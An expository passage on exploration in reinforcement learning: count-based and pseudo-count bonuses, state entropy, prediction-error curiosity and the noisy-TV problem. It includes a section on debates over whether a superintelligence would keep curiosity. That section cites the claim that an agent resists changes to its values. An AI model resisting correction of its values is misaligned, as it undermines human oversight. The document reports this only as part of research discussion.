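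In 1974, Michael Rothschild brought into economics the result that an optimal agent may never learn which option is best. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that this result depends on discounting, because Kelly proved in 1981 that the Gittins rule leads to complete learning when the agent does not discount future rewards. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, extend the result to agents that choose from a continuous range. For example, a shop may not know which of two demand curves it faces, when both predict the same sales at one price. Near that price, the shop learns very little from each sale. If the little it learns moves its price closer still, it learns even less from the next sale. Loertscher and McLennan prove that an agent following an optimal policy can get stuck at such a point if it discounts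 the future heavily enough.

### When the world keeps changing

In all these examples, the facts stay fixed while the agent learns them. Suppose instead that option B has a 5% chance of being redrawn in each round, again with a 0.4 chance of the good version. An agent that has just seen B yield 0 should switch to A, but the chance that B has become good climbs back towards 0.4 with each round. To earn the highest long-run average reward, the agent should take A for 12 rounds after B yields 0, try B again on the 13th, and stay with B until it next yields 0.

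This agent alternates forever, like the diner with her curry and soup. She alternated because of satiation, but the agent would stop once it knew that B would never change again.

Permanent experimenting does not always involve variety, either. Kudinova (2023) analyses an agent that can improve an uncertain option by training it. If training is likely enough to work, the agent experiments with that one option forever. Even when no good news arrives, the chance that training has helped offsets this negative evidence.

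### Agents that learned to explore without a bonus

These calculations describe agents that already follow the best policy, but a real agent has to learn its policy. In recent experiments, agents trained on task reward alone have learned to explore, mostly through *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent trains on many related tasks to learn how to learn a new one.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to choose among three slot machines with unknown payoffs, and to cross a small grid with holes in it. They rewarded it only for success at the task, and replaced each set of payoffs or grid after a random number of episodes, varying the average number. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the average for random play and 1 is the score of a player who knows the answer in advance.

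| Average episodes before a change | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

When every episode brought a new problem, nothing the agent learned could help it later, and it did no better than chance. Scores also fell when Rentschler and Roberts shortened the agent's memory. Cutting it from 1,024 tokens to 32 lowered the slot-machine score to −0.05, and the grid score fell to 0.12 with 256 tokens. These scores measure exploration only indirectly, but a record of the agent's movements on one grid fits the same account. Its visits spread outward from the start and later concentrated on the paths to the nearest goal. In some runs, the agent found the goal early by luck and stopped exploring, as expected from the two-option example.

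However, the agent did not gather its own training data. Rentschler and Roberts generated the data with random actions, which provided the exploration that designers usually want a bonus to produce. The experiment supports the claim that task reward can teach an agent when to explore, but it doesn't show how an agent finds its first reward in a place like the Doom maze.

Rentschler and Roberts also expected exploration to disappear if training gave no credit for rewards in later episodes. Exploration persisted with the slot machines, but the grid score dropped from 0.67 to 0.41. They suggest that the model's estimates varied as if it were drawing a random guess from the plausible payoffs and acting on it, which resembles an established method called *Thompson sampling*. If they are right, an agent can try varied options without liking novelty or calculating the value of information.

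Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a language model up to three attempts at the same task, with a written reflection after each failure. The training objective was

reward in attempt 1 + 0.6 × reward in attempt 2 + 0.36 × reward in attempt 3

A failed first attempt can therefore be worthwhile if it reveals something that makes the second succeed. The comparison agents trained on the same number of attempts, but with each attempt treated separately. The multi-attempt agents did better by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Their Minesweeper games also varied more. The language model already had some of that variety before training, and ordinary training removed more of it than multi-attempt training did.

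A third method changes how training scores the agent. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, score a policy by the best result it would get in several tries, while allowing for uncertainty about the rewards. In one of their examples, exactly one of two options gives a reward of 1, and there is a 75% chance that it is the first. An agent with one try should always take the first option. An agent that keeps the better of two tries gains nothing by repeating an option, and does best if it takes the first option 75% of the time. This raises its expected score from 0.75 to about 0.81. Once the agent knows which option gives the reward, it does best to take that option every time, however many tries it has. On a set of simplified Atari games, the method outperformed a standard algorithm with a bonus for acting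 unpredictably.

Other results support keeping a bonus. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that language agents trained only on tasks gained little from a separate exploration phase, and often did worse with one. Agents that were also rewarded for exploring during training benefited consistently. Even agents trained only on the exploration reward outperformed the original model on the tasks. These results probably differ from Jiang and colleagues' because ordinary task training does not reward agents for finding information that becomes useful only in a later attempt.

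Designers may also want an agent to explore before they have chosen a task. Without a goal, the value of information is undefined, and novelty can serve as a substitute. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards as ways of teaching an agent how its environment works. On visual tasks made up of recombined parts, rewarding novelty both within the current episode and over the agent's lifetime prepared agents best for new tasks. Novelty bonuses can therefore be useful even though an ideal agent with a known goal would not need them.

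### Whether the agent would keep any variety

None of these experiments shows that the agents valued exploring. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares (2023), who writes about risks from advanced AI, separates three meanings of curiosity: a kind of fun that people care about for its own sake, a drive that evolution used to make animals explore, and a set of behaviours that help an agent understand the world, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until it makes sense. Soares expects a capable AI to need the behaviours, but he denies that it must therefore have the drive or care about the fun. For example, the agent choosing between A and B explores exactly as much as it should without having the drive or caring about the fun.

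Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2009 about his paperclip machine. At first, it would devote a lot of resources to finding better ways to make paperclips. As the discoveries became smaller, it would shift resources from searching to production. He added that much of the search could be abstract thought instead of physical trials, in which case even the exploratory phase might contain little varied activity.

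Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies. It cannot calculate the best recipe in advance, so it spends a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind once. Once it expects negligible improvement from further trials, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. It knows that a human would find this boring, but it has no reason to care.

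By stipulation, the eater in the example values only the number of cheesecakes, weighted by how tasty they are, and neither repetition nor time changes the taste. This excludes a love of variety from the start, so the example can't show that a future AI would want the same thing. It does show that an agent without a love of variety doesn't gain one by searching optimally.

Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for an AI to give itself a love of discovery. One objection is that curiosity often brings benefits nobody could have calculated, as when someone pokes at an odd patch of soil and finds buried treasure. They reply that an AI could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might then investigate every strange noise, but look at discoloured soil only when doing so takes little effort. They compare adding a love of discovery to taking a drug that makes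 opening car doors delightful, which would not help with the shopping.

They also suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with the more efficient calculation. This is less convincing, because they argue elsewhere in the essay that an agent resists changes to what it currently values. By that reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would want to keep valuing it. The suggestion works only for an AI that has the drive but does not endorse it. They allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies as ends in themselves, as humans did, which could happen through a training bonus.

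Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky in online discussions, replied that boredom is a basic instrumental drive which almost any goal-directed agent will acquire, because an agent stuck in one place searches badly. In his example, a gold-mining machine would tire of scientific research that had stopped producing useful results, though never of digging holes. He also argued that exploration would last for a very long time, rather than soon giving way to endless repetition, because learning how best to expand through a galaxy requires galaxy-scale experiments.

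Another participant asked whether an AI could ever be sure that it had found the best possible moment to repeat, but it wouldn't need to be sure. The agent with the coin stops while still uncertain, because the information from another flip wouldn't be worth getting. Tyler's point about scale is stronger, and the cheesecake example already allows for a million years of variety. An agent's surroundings might also keep changing, in which case it would never have reason to stop checking. But the agent would vary its behavior only where it had something useful left to learn. The gold-mining machine, for example, might try thousands of drill designs while digging identical holes.

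One reader objected that Tyler was confusing bored behaviour with the experience of boredom, and compared his claim to saying that a machine feels hunger whenever it needs fuel. Tyler answered that feelings were a side issue, because the dispute was about whether such agents would create a worthless future. His argument gives a good reason to expect varied behaviour from capable agents for a long time, but no reason to think they would give up anything to preserve variety once it stopped being useful, as people who love variety are willing to do.

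A group of agents may be able to explore efficiently without any one of them leading a varied life. A commenter on Soares's essay imagines a fleet of robots that share everything they learn. Each robot could commit fanatically to a single theory of the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared model would learn from all of them. Animals can't copy experience from one brain to another, so each has to do much of its own exploring.

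John David Pressman, who writes about language models, argued in 2025 that working agents will need something like boredom, whatever their goals are. A model that generates each word from the words before it can get caught in a loop, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Designers therefore need a mechanism that interrupts repetition, and Pressman interprets human boredom as loop prevention over several timescales. Boredom could also increase exploration whenever learning slows down. He is almost certain that functional agents will have some version of boredom, but people would find some versions worthless, so he tentatively gives a 90% chance that AI successors would get bored in a way that matters.

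Such a mechanism could produce variety even when the value of information is zero, which neither Tyler's argument nor the two-option example allows. If it interrupted every kind of repetition, the agent would sometimes leave its best option for no further benefit, as a person who loves variety does. But the agent would also be worse at any job that requires repetition, so designers would have a reason to limit the mechanism to loops in which the agent achieves nothing. With that limit, it would not interrupt a machine making its billionth useful paperclip.

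Pressman's estimate also depends on how closely the mechanism would match human boredom. He assumes that any capable agent would converge on most human behaviour. A reader objected that future AIs might get the same useful behaviour from different mechanisms, without the by-products of the human version. In *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that an AI that experienced boredom would not be bored by the same things as a human. For example, a mechanism that detects repeated words might not register a paraphrase as repetition, so the agent could keep rewording what a human reader would recognise as the same statement forever.

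## Rewarding rarely visited states

An agent can search well without preferring variety, so a designer who wants that preference has to write it into the reward, and must first choose a measure of novelty. The simplest measure is a count. The agent keeps a tally, N, of its visits to each state, or of the times it has taken each action there, and receives a bonus of

β / √N

where β sets the size of the bonus. The robot in the four-room example earned this bonus. The curve could pass for a description of boredom, since the hundredth visit pays a tenth of what the first did, but it comes from statistics.

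### Where the square root comes from

Suppose an action gives a reward between 0 and 1 that varies from one try to the next, and the agent averages the rewards it has received. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this average is likely to be from the true one. With a probability of at least 95%, the error after N tries is at most 1.36/√N. This limit is 0.27 after 25 tries and 0.14 after 100, so halving it takes four times as many tries.

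Strehl and Littman (2008) turned this margin of error into a bonus in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent adds β/√N to its estimate of each action's reward, so it treats an uncertain action as about as good as the evidence allows. The agent collects a high reward if the action is that good; otherwise, trying it shrinks the margin, and the agent soon stops choosing it.

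They proved that in any world with a finite number of states and actions, the agent's policy is, with high probability, close to the best possible on all but a limited number of steps. This limit grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of states and actions. The proof does not establish when the poor steps will occur, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its world and will make new mistakes there.

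The guarantee is a poor guide to actual running times. For ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1 in total reward, the limit is about 400 billion poor steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best lower bound that Strehl and Littman cite is 4,000 in the same case. Their proof also requires a β more than ten times the largest reward available in one step.

Statisticians have since found better bonuses. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes one derived from Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how much outcomes vary. It reduces the reward lost during learning to the theoretical minimum, up to logarithmic factors. A sharper inequality would be no reason to change the bonus curve if the curve described what somebody enjoys.

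In the version Strehl and Littman analysed, the count also stops at a fixed maximum. Once every action has reached it, the bonuses are all equal and no longer favour any action. For their purposes, a preference for variety should disappear once it is no longer needed.

### The preference in the formula

While the bonus lasts, it ranks some histories above others. Suppose the tally includes the present visit, so that the first visit to a state pays β, the second β/√2, and so on. Then N visits to one state pay

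β × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N) ≈ 2β√N

Viteri and colleagues use precise limits for the sum in brackets, which lies between 2√(N + 1) − 2 and 2√N. An agent that has visited n states N₁, N₂, …, Nₙ times has therefore collected, without discounting, about

2β × (√N₁ + √N₂ + … + √Nₙ)

This sum of square roots has the form of the Dixit–Stiglitz function. With ρ = 0.5, a consumer's utility is U = (√x₁ + √x₂ + … + √xₙ)², and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If each x is a number of visits instead of a portion, the agent's total bonus is about 2β√U. This approximate bonus always rises with U, so under the approximation the agent ranks visit histories the same way the cook with ρ = 0.5 ranked menus.

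With β = 1, a hundred visits pay the following amounts.

| How the agent spends 100 visits | Exact bonus | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| All in one state | 18.6 | 20 |
| 25 in each of four states | 34.6 | 40 |
| 4 in each of 25 states | 69.6 | 100 |
| One in each of 100 states | 100 | 200 |

The approximation overestimates the total bonus by between 1 and 1.46 for each state visited. This error hardly matters when each state has many visits, but it doubles the total when each has only one. The Dixit–Stiglitz form therefore overstates the preference for variety when each state is visited only once. Under that form, visiting a hundred different states once each gives ten times the total bonus of visiting one state a hundred times, but the actual total is only 5.4 times as large.

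Taking the square root of U also affects how the bonus compares with task reward. If the agent doubles its visits to every state, U doubles but the bonus rises by only about 41%, so variety adds less and less to the total as the agent's history grows.

Like the Dixit–Stiglitz function, the undiscounted sum ignores order. Four visits to A followed by four to B give a total bonus of 5.57, and so do eight visits that alternate. Switching itself adds no reward, but with a discount factor of 0.9, alternating scores slightly higher, at 4.21 against 4.09, because the agent collects the large first-visit bonus from B sooner.

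A steeper curve would express a stronger preference for variety but make the bonus worse at guiding exploration. With a bonus of β/N, visiting a hundred different states once each would yield a total bonus 19 times as large as visiting one state a hundred times. However, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus that shrinks this fast cannot support a guarantee like Strehl and Littman's. The bonus shrinks faster than the margin of error in the agent's estimates, so an agent with bad luck at the start may abandon a good action too early.

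### Why the preference fades

A state's visit count N never falls, so its bonus β/√N never rises. If the state's task reward is lower than the best by d, the bonus can make up the difference only while β/√N is greater than d, so the agent visits the state about (β/d)² times at most. In the four-room example, β was 1 and the gap was 0.2, so the trips to the store room stopped at a count of 25. Halving the gap would have raised the limit to 100.

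States with equal task rewards have no such limit, but the agent gains less and less by varying which ones it visits. Suppose a robot makes 12 visits a day among four rooms, with β = 1. On the first day, three visits to each room yield a total bonus of 9.1, while 12 visits to one room yield 5.6. After a hundred days of equal visits, both plans yield about 0.69 a day, and the advantage of variety has shrunk to 0.005.

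Viteri and colleagues prove a general version for a world with four possible observations. The total bonus grows without limit, but after H steps it is at most 4√H. After a million steps, the average is at most 0.004 per step.

The preference does persist in a world that never runs out of new states. The agent can collect the full β on every step, and if β exceeds the best one-step task reward, it has no reason to return to the task. Depending on the size of the world, the same formula can therefore produce an agent that stops seeking new states or one that seeks them forever, and neither resembles a person who wants a modest amount of novelty throughout life.

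One well-known rule, UCB (upper confidence bound), does let the value of a neglected option recover. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) cites this method for bandit problems in support of a count-based bonus for language models. In its standard form the bonus is √(2 ln t / N), where t is the total number of choices the agent has made and N is the number of times it has chosen this option. An option tried 25 times has a bonus of 0.74 after a thousand choices. If the agent then ignores it, the bonus reaches 1.05 after a million. This slow rise leads the agent to retry options it may have dismissed because of bad luck, but it is much too slow to describe a person who tires of a food and wants it again a few days later.

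### Counts that restart

Training often consists of *episodes*, separate runs that each begin from a starting position. Some designers count visits only within the current episode. Hou and colleagues describe the resulting *episodic bonuses* as rewards for states the agent has not yet visited in the current episode.

If the four-room robot's visit counts reset to zero every morning, touring the rooms gives a total bonus of 9.1 each day, and staying in one room gives 5.6. This partly fixes the problem with lifetime counts, because the advantage of variety no longer fades and a room becomes worth visiting again after a gap.

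But a room's value returns at a fixed time each day, regardless of when the robot last visited. A room it left one minute before the reset is then worth as much as one it has not seen for a month, and no room regains value between resets. The robot can also earn the maximum by making exactly the same tour every day, like the player who forgets the same game each night.

If a lifetime count were added to the episodic one, the agent would favour a different tour each day, at least until the lifetime bonus faded. Keller and colleagues got their best results on visual tasks by combining these two kinds of novelty.

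Episodic counts can also depend on information the agent cannot observe. In *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues point out that leading methods for MiniGrid, a set of simulated mazes, rely on exact counts from the simulator. The agent sees only part of its maze, so it could not produce these counts itself.

### What counts as the same state

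Counting visits requires a rule for when two situations are the same. Suppose the robot spends all 100 visits in one room, and its lamp cycles through four shades. If the designer counts rooms, the robot earns 18.6. If the designer counts combinations of room and shade, it earns 34.6, the same as if it had split its visits evenly among four rooms with steady lamps. If the designer counts camera images and every image is slightly different, it earns 100.

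This is the *relabelling problem*. Dividing one state into k equally common labels multiplies the approximate bonus by √k, although nothing in the world has changed. If only one of four rooms has a changing lamp, that room has four of the seven labels. A robot that spreads its visits evenly over the labels then spends 57% of its time there instead of 25%. This design would suit Yudkowsky's imagined aliens, who find a new shade of pixel refreshing. The display of random digits in Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine attracts a count-maximising agent for a similar reason.

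Designers can merge labels to avoid such results. One method listed in the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) converts each state to a short hash code and counts the codes, so states that share a code count as one. A code that discards brightness would merge the four shades, but it might also merge a lit warning light with an unlit one. The choice of code therefore determines which differences count as variety, and the formula β/√N does not specify which code to use.

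Coarse labels cause the opposite error. Ramesh and colleagues describe a corridor of alternating blue and white tiles that ends, after about a thousand steps, in a run of blue ones. The agent sees only the tile beneath it. A tally of colours has recorded about 500 visits to each by then, so another blue tile earns almost nothing even though the pattern has changed. *Random network distillation*, a novelty bonus that measures how badly one neural network predicts another's output for the current image, also failed to respond to the change.

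Their own method trains the agent to predict sums of features over a stretch of future steps, and rewards it where several predictors are wrong and disagree. Novelty therefore depends partly on the sequence, not just on the present view. The method produced a clear spike of reward at the end of the corridor. They also tested it on a lock with 100 stages and ten possible actions at each, where a single wrong action ruins the attempt. After 20 million frames, agents using random network distillation reached stage 46 on average, while agents using the longer predictions reached the last stage in all ten runs.

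### Pseudo-counts

Exact counts fail in video games because the same image rarely appears twice. Almost every image would have a count of zero, so the agent could not tell a familiar scene with one changed pixel from a new room. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the exact count with a *pseudo-count*, an estimate of how familiar an image is.

The estimate comes from a *density model*, a program that learns from the images seen so far how probable each image is. The calculation has four steps.

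1. The model gives the new image a probability ρ.
2. The model learns from the image once and gives it a new probability, ρ′.
3. The designer asks what ordinary tally would have produced the same change. If the image had occurred N̂ times among n̂ images, then ρ = N̂/n̂ before the update and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1) after it.
4. Solving these two equations gives N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

The pseudo-count is high if one further sighting barely changes the image's probability, because the model had already learned the image well, and low if the probability rises sharply. Bellemare and colleagues gave the agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count and the 0.01 stops the bonus from becoming infinite. They chose the weight of 0.05 after trying several values, and it is far below the weight in Strehl and Littman's proof.

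| Image | ρ | ρ′ | Pseudo-count | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen twice in 100, by a model that only counts | 0.0200 | 0.0297 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Never seen, but similar to many others | 0.0100 | 0.0120 | 4.9 | 0.02 |
| Never seen, and unlike any other | 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The second image has never occurred, yet its pseudo-count is higher than that of the first. Familiarity spreads from one image to others that resemble it, much as satiation does in McAlister's model.

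Bellemare and colleagues first tested the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They made the chicken wait for 250,000 frames, walk upwards for 250,000, and then repeat both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the real count. It also rose slightly while the chicken waited at the start, because the two scenes are similar. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures and in a different ratio, but the start still had the higher one.

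The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of trap-filled rooms in which points are rare. Most published agents had scored close to zero and seen few of the 24 rooms in the first level. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus learned to pass through 15 rooms consistently. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, higher than any earlier published score.

Later methods have surpassed those results. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple density model with a neural network. In 2019, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on the game by recording promising places, returning to them and exploring from there. The 2016 result still matters as evidence that a count-based bonus can work where exact counting is useless.

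The bonus did not help in every game. In a second experiment on 60 Atari games, a standard learning algorithm failed to do at least 50% better than random play in 15 games. Adding the bonus reduced that number to ten. Many of the other games are easy enough to learn with random exploration, so a bonus helps less there.

Pseudo-counts do not solve the relabelling problem, because the density model now determines which images count as similar. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address where this similarity should come from. If the model treated brightness as a major difference, the robot would again earn a bonus for watching its lamp.

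A human-like preference for variety would need the bonus for a familiar image to recover after the image has been absent for a while, but the method also rules this out. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, the theory requires the model to learn more slowly as time passes. If a designer instead used a model that always gave 1% weight to the latest image and 99% to its earlier estimate, the pseudo-count would be 99ρ, where ρ is the probability the model assigns to the image. ρ would shrink by 1% on every step without the image. An image that had filled a fifth of the agent's recent experience would have a pseudo-count of about 20 and, with β = 1, a bonus of 0.22. After 300 steps without it, the pseudo-count would be about 1 and the bonus about 1.

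This is gradual recovery, like that of the diner's taste for curry. The drawback is that the pseudo-count no longer measures how much evidence the agent has gathered, so the argument from margins of error no longer applies. In a changing world, though, old evidence becomes less informative, so the recovery could be useful as well as lifelike.

### Spreading visits evenly

Another approach scores the agent's whole pattern of visits at once. If d(s) is the share of its time that an agent spends in state s, the *state-visitation entropy* is

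H = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

where Σ means adding up over all states. An agent that never leaves one room scores 0, and one that divides its time equally among four rooms scores 2 bits, the maximum. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 1.36.

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gives a method that can get as close as desired to maximum entropy. It needs one routine that estimates where a policy spends its time and another that finds a good policy for any given reward. The method alternates between them, and in each round it converts the entropy target into a new bonus for the states its policies have rarely visited so far.

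Entropy and the count-based bonus both favour even visits, but entropy depends on each state's share of visits, not on the total number. The preference therefore does not weaken as the agent takes more steps. An agent that divides its time equally among four rooms still scores 2 bits after a million steps. The relabelling problem remains, because four equally common shades of lamp in one room also score 2 bits.

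The definition of d(s) matters too. If designers average d(s) over many runs, an agent can score well without any variety within a single run. Viteri and colleagues give an example with three states in which every policy that maximises this entropy picks a state at random and stays there, so the states receive equal time only across runs. The economists' representative consumer has the same problem.

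Designers can instead measure the spread of visits within a single run. In an example from *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023), the best path visits every state once within the first 15 steps. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026), Adamczyk, Kamoski and colleagues aim for uniform coverage in the long run. They calculate the reward from the pattern of visits, without repeated trial runs to estimate that pattern. In simple grid worlds without randomness, their method explored about as well as methods that use such runs.

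Perfectly even coverage would be an odd preference for a person, since it means eating the least favourite dish as often as the best one. Combining entropy with task reward gives a more familiar preference. If an agent can freely choose how to divide its time among options, and maximises average task reward plus β times entropy (measured with natural logarithms), the best share for each option is proportional to e^(reward/β). With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and β = 0.2, the agent spends 73% of its time on the better option and 27% on the other indefinitely, whereas with a count-based bonus it would eventually stop visiting the second option.

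This taste for variety lasts indefinitely, even with only two options, and the favourite is still chosen most often. But entropy, like the sum of square roots, doesn't depend on order. A diner with this preference would be as content to eat curry for 73 days in a row and then soup for 27 as to mix the same meals over the 100 days.

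## Rewarding surprise, and the noisy-TV problem

A visit count records how often an agent has been somewhere, not whether it can predict what happens there. A robot that has entered a workshop 25 times may still not know what most of the levers do. A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for wrong predictions about what comes next, so the robot keeps getting rewards for pulling the levers until it can predict what they do. Agents with this bonus have learned to play many video games without any reward from the game. But the bonus also rewards randomness, which causes the noisy-TV problem.

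### How the bonus works

Besides its policy, the agent needs a *forward model*, a program that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. Each step then has five parts.

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The forward model predicts what the agent will observe next.
3. The agent acts and observes the result.
4. The agent receives a bonus equal to the squared difference between the prediction and the result.
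5. The forward model trains on the result, so that its next prediction should be better.

Suppose the robot pulls a lever that turns on a lamp of brightness 1. If the model predicted 0.2, the bonus is 0.8², or 0.64. If training then moves the prediction to 0.6, the bonus for the next pull is 0.16, and it soon falls to almost nothing. A similar second lever may earn only a small bonus even when first pulled, because the model can apply what it learned from the first lever. A count-based bonus would treat the second lever as entirely new.

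*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the bonus more generally as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Kidd and colleagues used the same measure of surprise with infants. Squared error is the version for a model whose predictions are all bell curves of the same width.

### Predicting only what concerns the agent

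Predicting every pixel of the next image is difficult and often pointless. Pathak and colleagues describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No practical model can predict where each leaf will be, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. Pathak and colleagues wanted a bonus that would ignore the leaves but still respond to things the agent can control and things that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else.

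Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* adds an *inverse model*, which looks at two consecutive images and guesses what action the agent took between them. To do this, it learns to summarise each image as a list of numbers, called *features*. It gains nothing by including details that don't help to identify the action, so the leaves should drop out. The forward model then predicts the features of the next image instead of its pixels, and the bonus is

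bonus = (η/2) × (distance between predicted and actual features)²

where η sets the scale. A possible weakness, which Burda and colleagues point out, is that the features may also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

In the Doom maze, agents that predicted pixels and agents that predicted features both learned to reach the goal from 270 steps away. From 350 steps away, only the agents that predicted features succeeded, in two thirds of their runs. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the bonus with random numbers, no agent found the goal, even from the nearer start.

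The agent that played *Super Mario Bros.* on this bonus alone learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying early would have limited it to scenery it could already predict. It got more than 30% of the way through the first level, but never got past a pit that requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. When Pathak and colleagues moved the agent to the third level and kept training it, it got stuck at a hard spot and its bonus fell to almost nothing. Its play then became worse than before the extra training, a decline they compare to boredom.

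Burda and colleagues later tested prediction-error bonuses in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with no task reward and no signal that a game had ended. Agents using inverse-model features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. With more computing power, an agent reached 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

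These scores reflect the design of the games as well as the bonus. In *Breakout*, a player scores by knocking out bricks, which leaves increasingly complicated patterns, and losing restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deliberately guide players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty scores points along the way. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, exploring had little to do with scoring, and curious agents could do worse than random ones.

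### The failure in numbers

Suppose a screen shows the result of a fair coin, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with a new flip at every step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the bonus, which is the squared error, stays at 0.25 per step forever. Next door is a room that the agent can learn. The squared error there is 1 on the first visit and halves with each visit, so the total bonus from the room can never exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

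| Steps spent there | Room's bonus on that step | Room's total | Screen's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2.00 | 25.00 |

The screen's total bonus overtakes the room's at the eighth step, but an agent that always chooses the larger immediate bonus leaves the room sooner. The room's bonus is no larger than the screen's on the third visit, and would be half as large on the fourth. The agent therefore leaves after two or three visits and never returns, although it could still remove between an eighth and a quarter of the original error.

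Lowering β doesn't make the room more attractive relative to the screen, because it shrinks both bonuses equally.

The bonus is also larger for sources that are more random. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives a lower average error (0.09) than a fair coin, so the agent prefers the fair coin. Burda and colleagues say that even an agent with a perfect model will seek out whatever is most random. They add that an agent can get stuck in the same way on a source that isn't truly random if its model is too simple, if it learns badly, or if it can't see the information it would need. For example, an agent without the key to an encrypted film could get stuck on it just as it would on static.

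### Experiments with a television

Pathak and colleagues tested a mild form of the problem by replacing 40% of the agent's view of the Doom maze with white noise. The agent that predicted features still solved the maze every time, while the one that predicted pixels struggled in a maze it had solved without the noise. The test showed that the features filter out irrelevant noise. It didn't show whether the agent would get stuck on noise it could seek out or switch on, because the noise covered the same part of the view wherever the agent went.

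Burda and colleagues tested the noisy-TV problem in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a single point for reaching it. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but with a prediction-error bonus it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, whether the model predicted inverse-model features or the output of a fixed random network. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

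The filter that worked against white noise fails when the agent has a remote control. Changing the channel is one of the agent's own actions, and the change of picture helps the inverse model identify that action. The features therefore keep information about the picture, and the agent can produce a new surprise by changing the channel again.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) discusses a related distraction in another maze simulator, where agents could change what they saw by firing a weapon. The paper's own bonus measures novelty by how many steps separate an observation from earlier ones. The view after a shot is only one step from the view before it, so firing earns no bonus.

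The noisy-TV problem can arise without a television in the environment. When researchers test agents on Atari games, they often make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random, so that the agent can't just memorise a winning sequence. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a prediction-error bonus learned to move back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary it couldn't know whether one more step would take it across, so its prediction was often wrong.

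In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues found another case in *Bank Heist*, a game in which the player drives through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places each time the car leaves one maze and enters another. An agent trained only on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's bonus kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor where the banks would appear.

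### Predicting a random network

One remedy is to have the agent predict something that always has a right answer. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) starts with a neural network whose connections are random and never change. This *target network* converts each image into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, the *predictor*, learns to reproduce the target's output on images the agent has seen. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, which tends to be high for images unlike those it has trained on.

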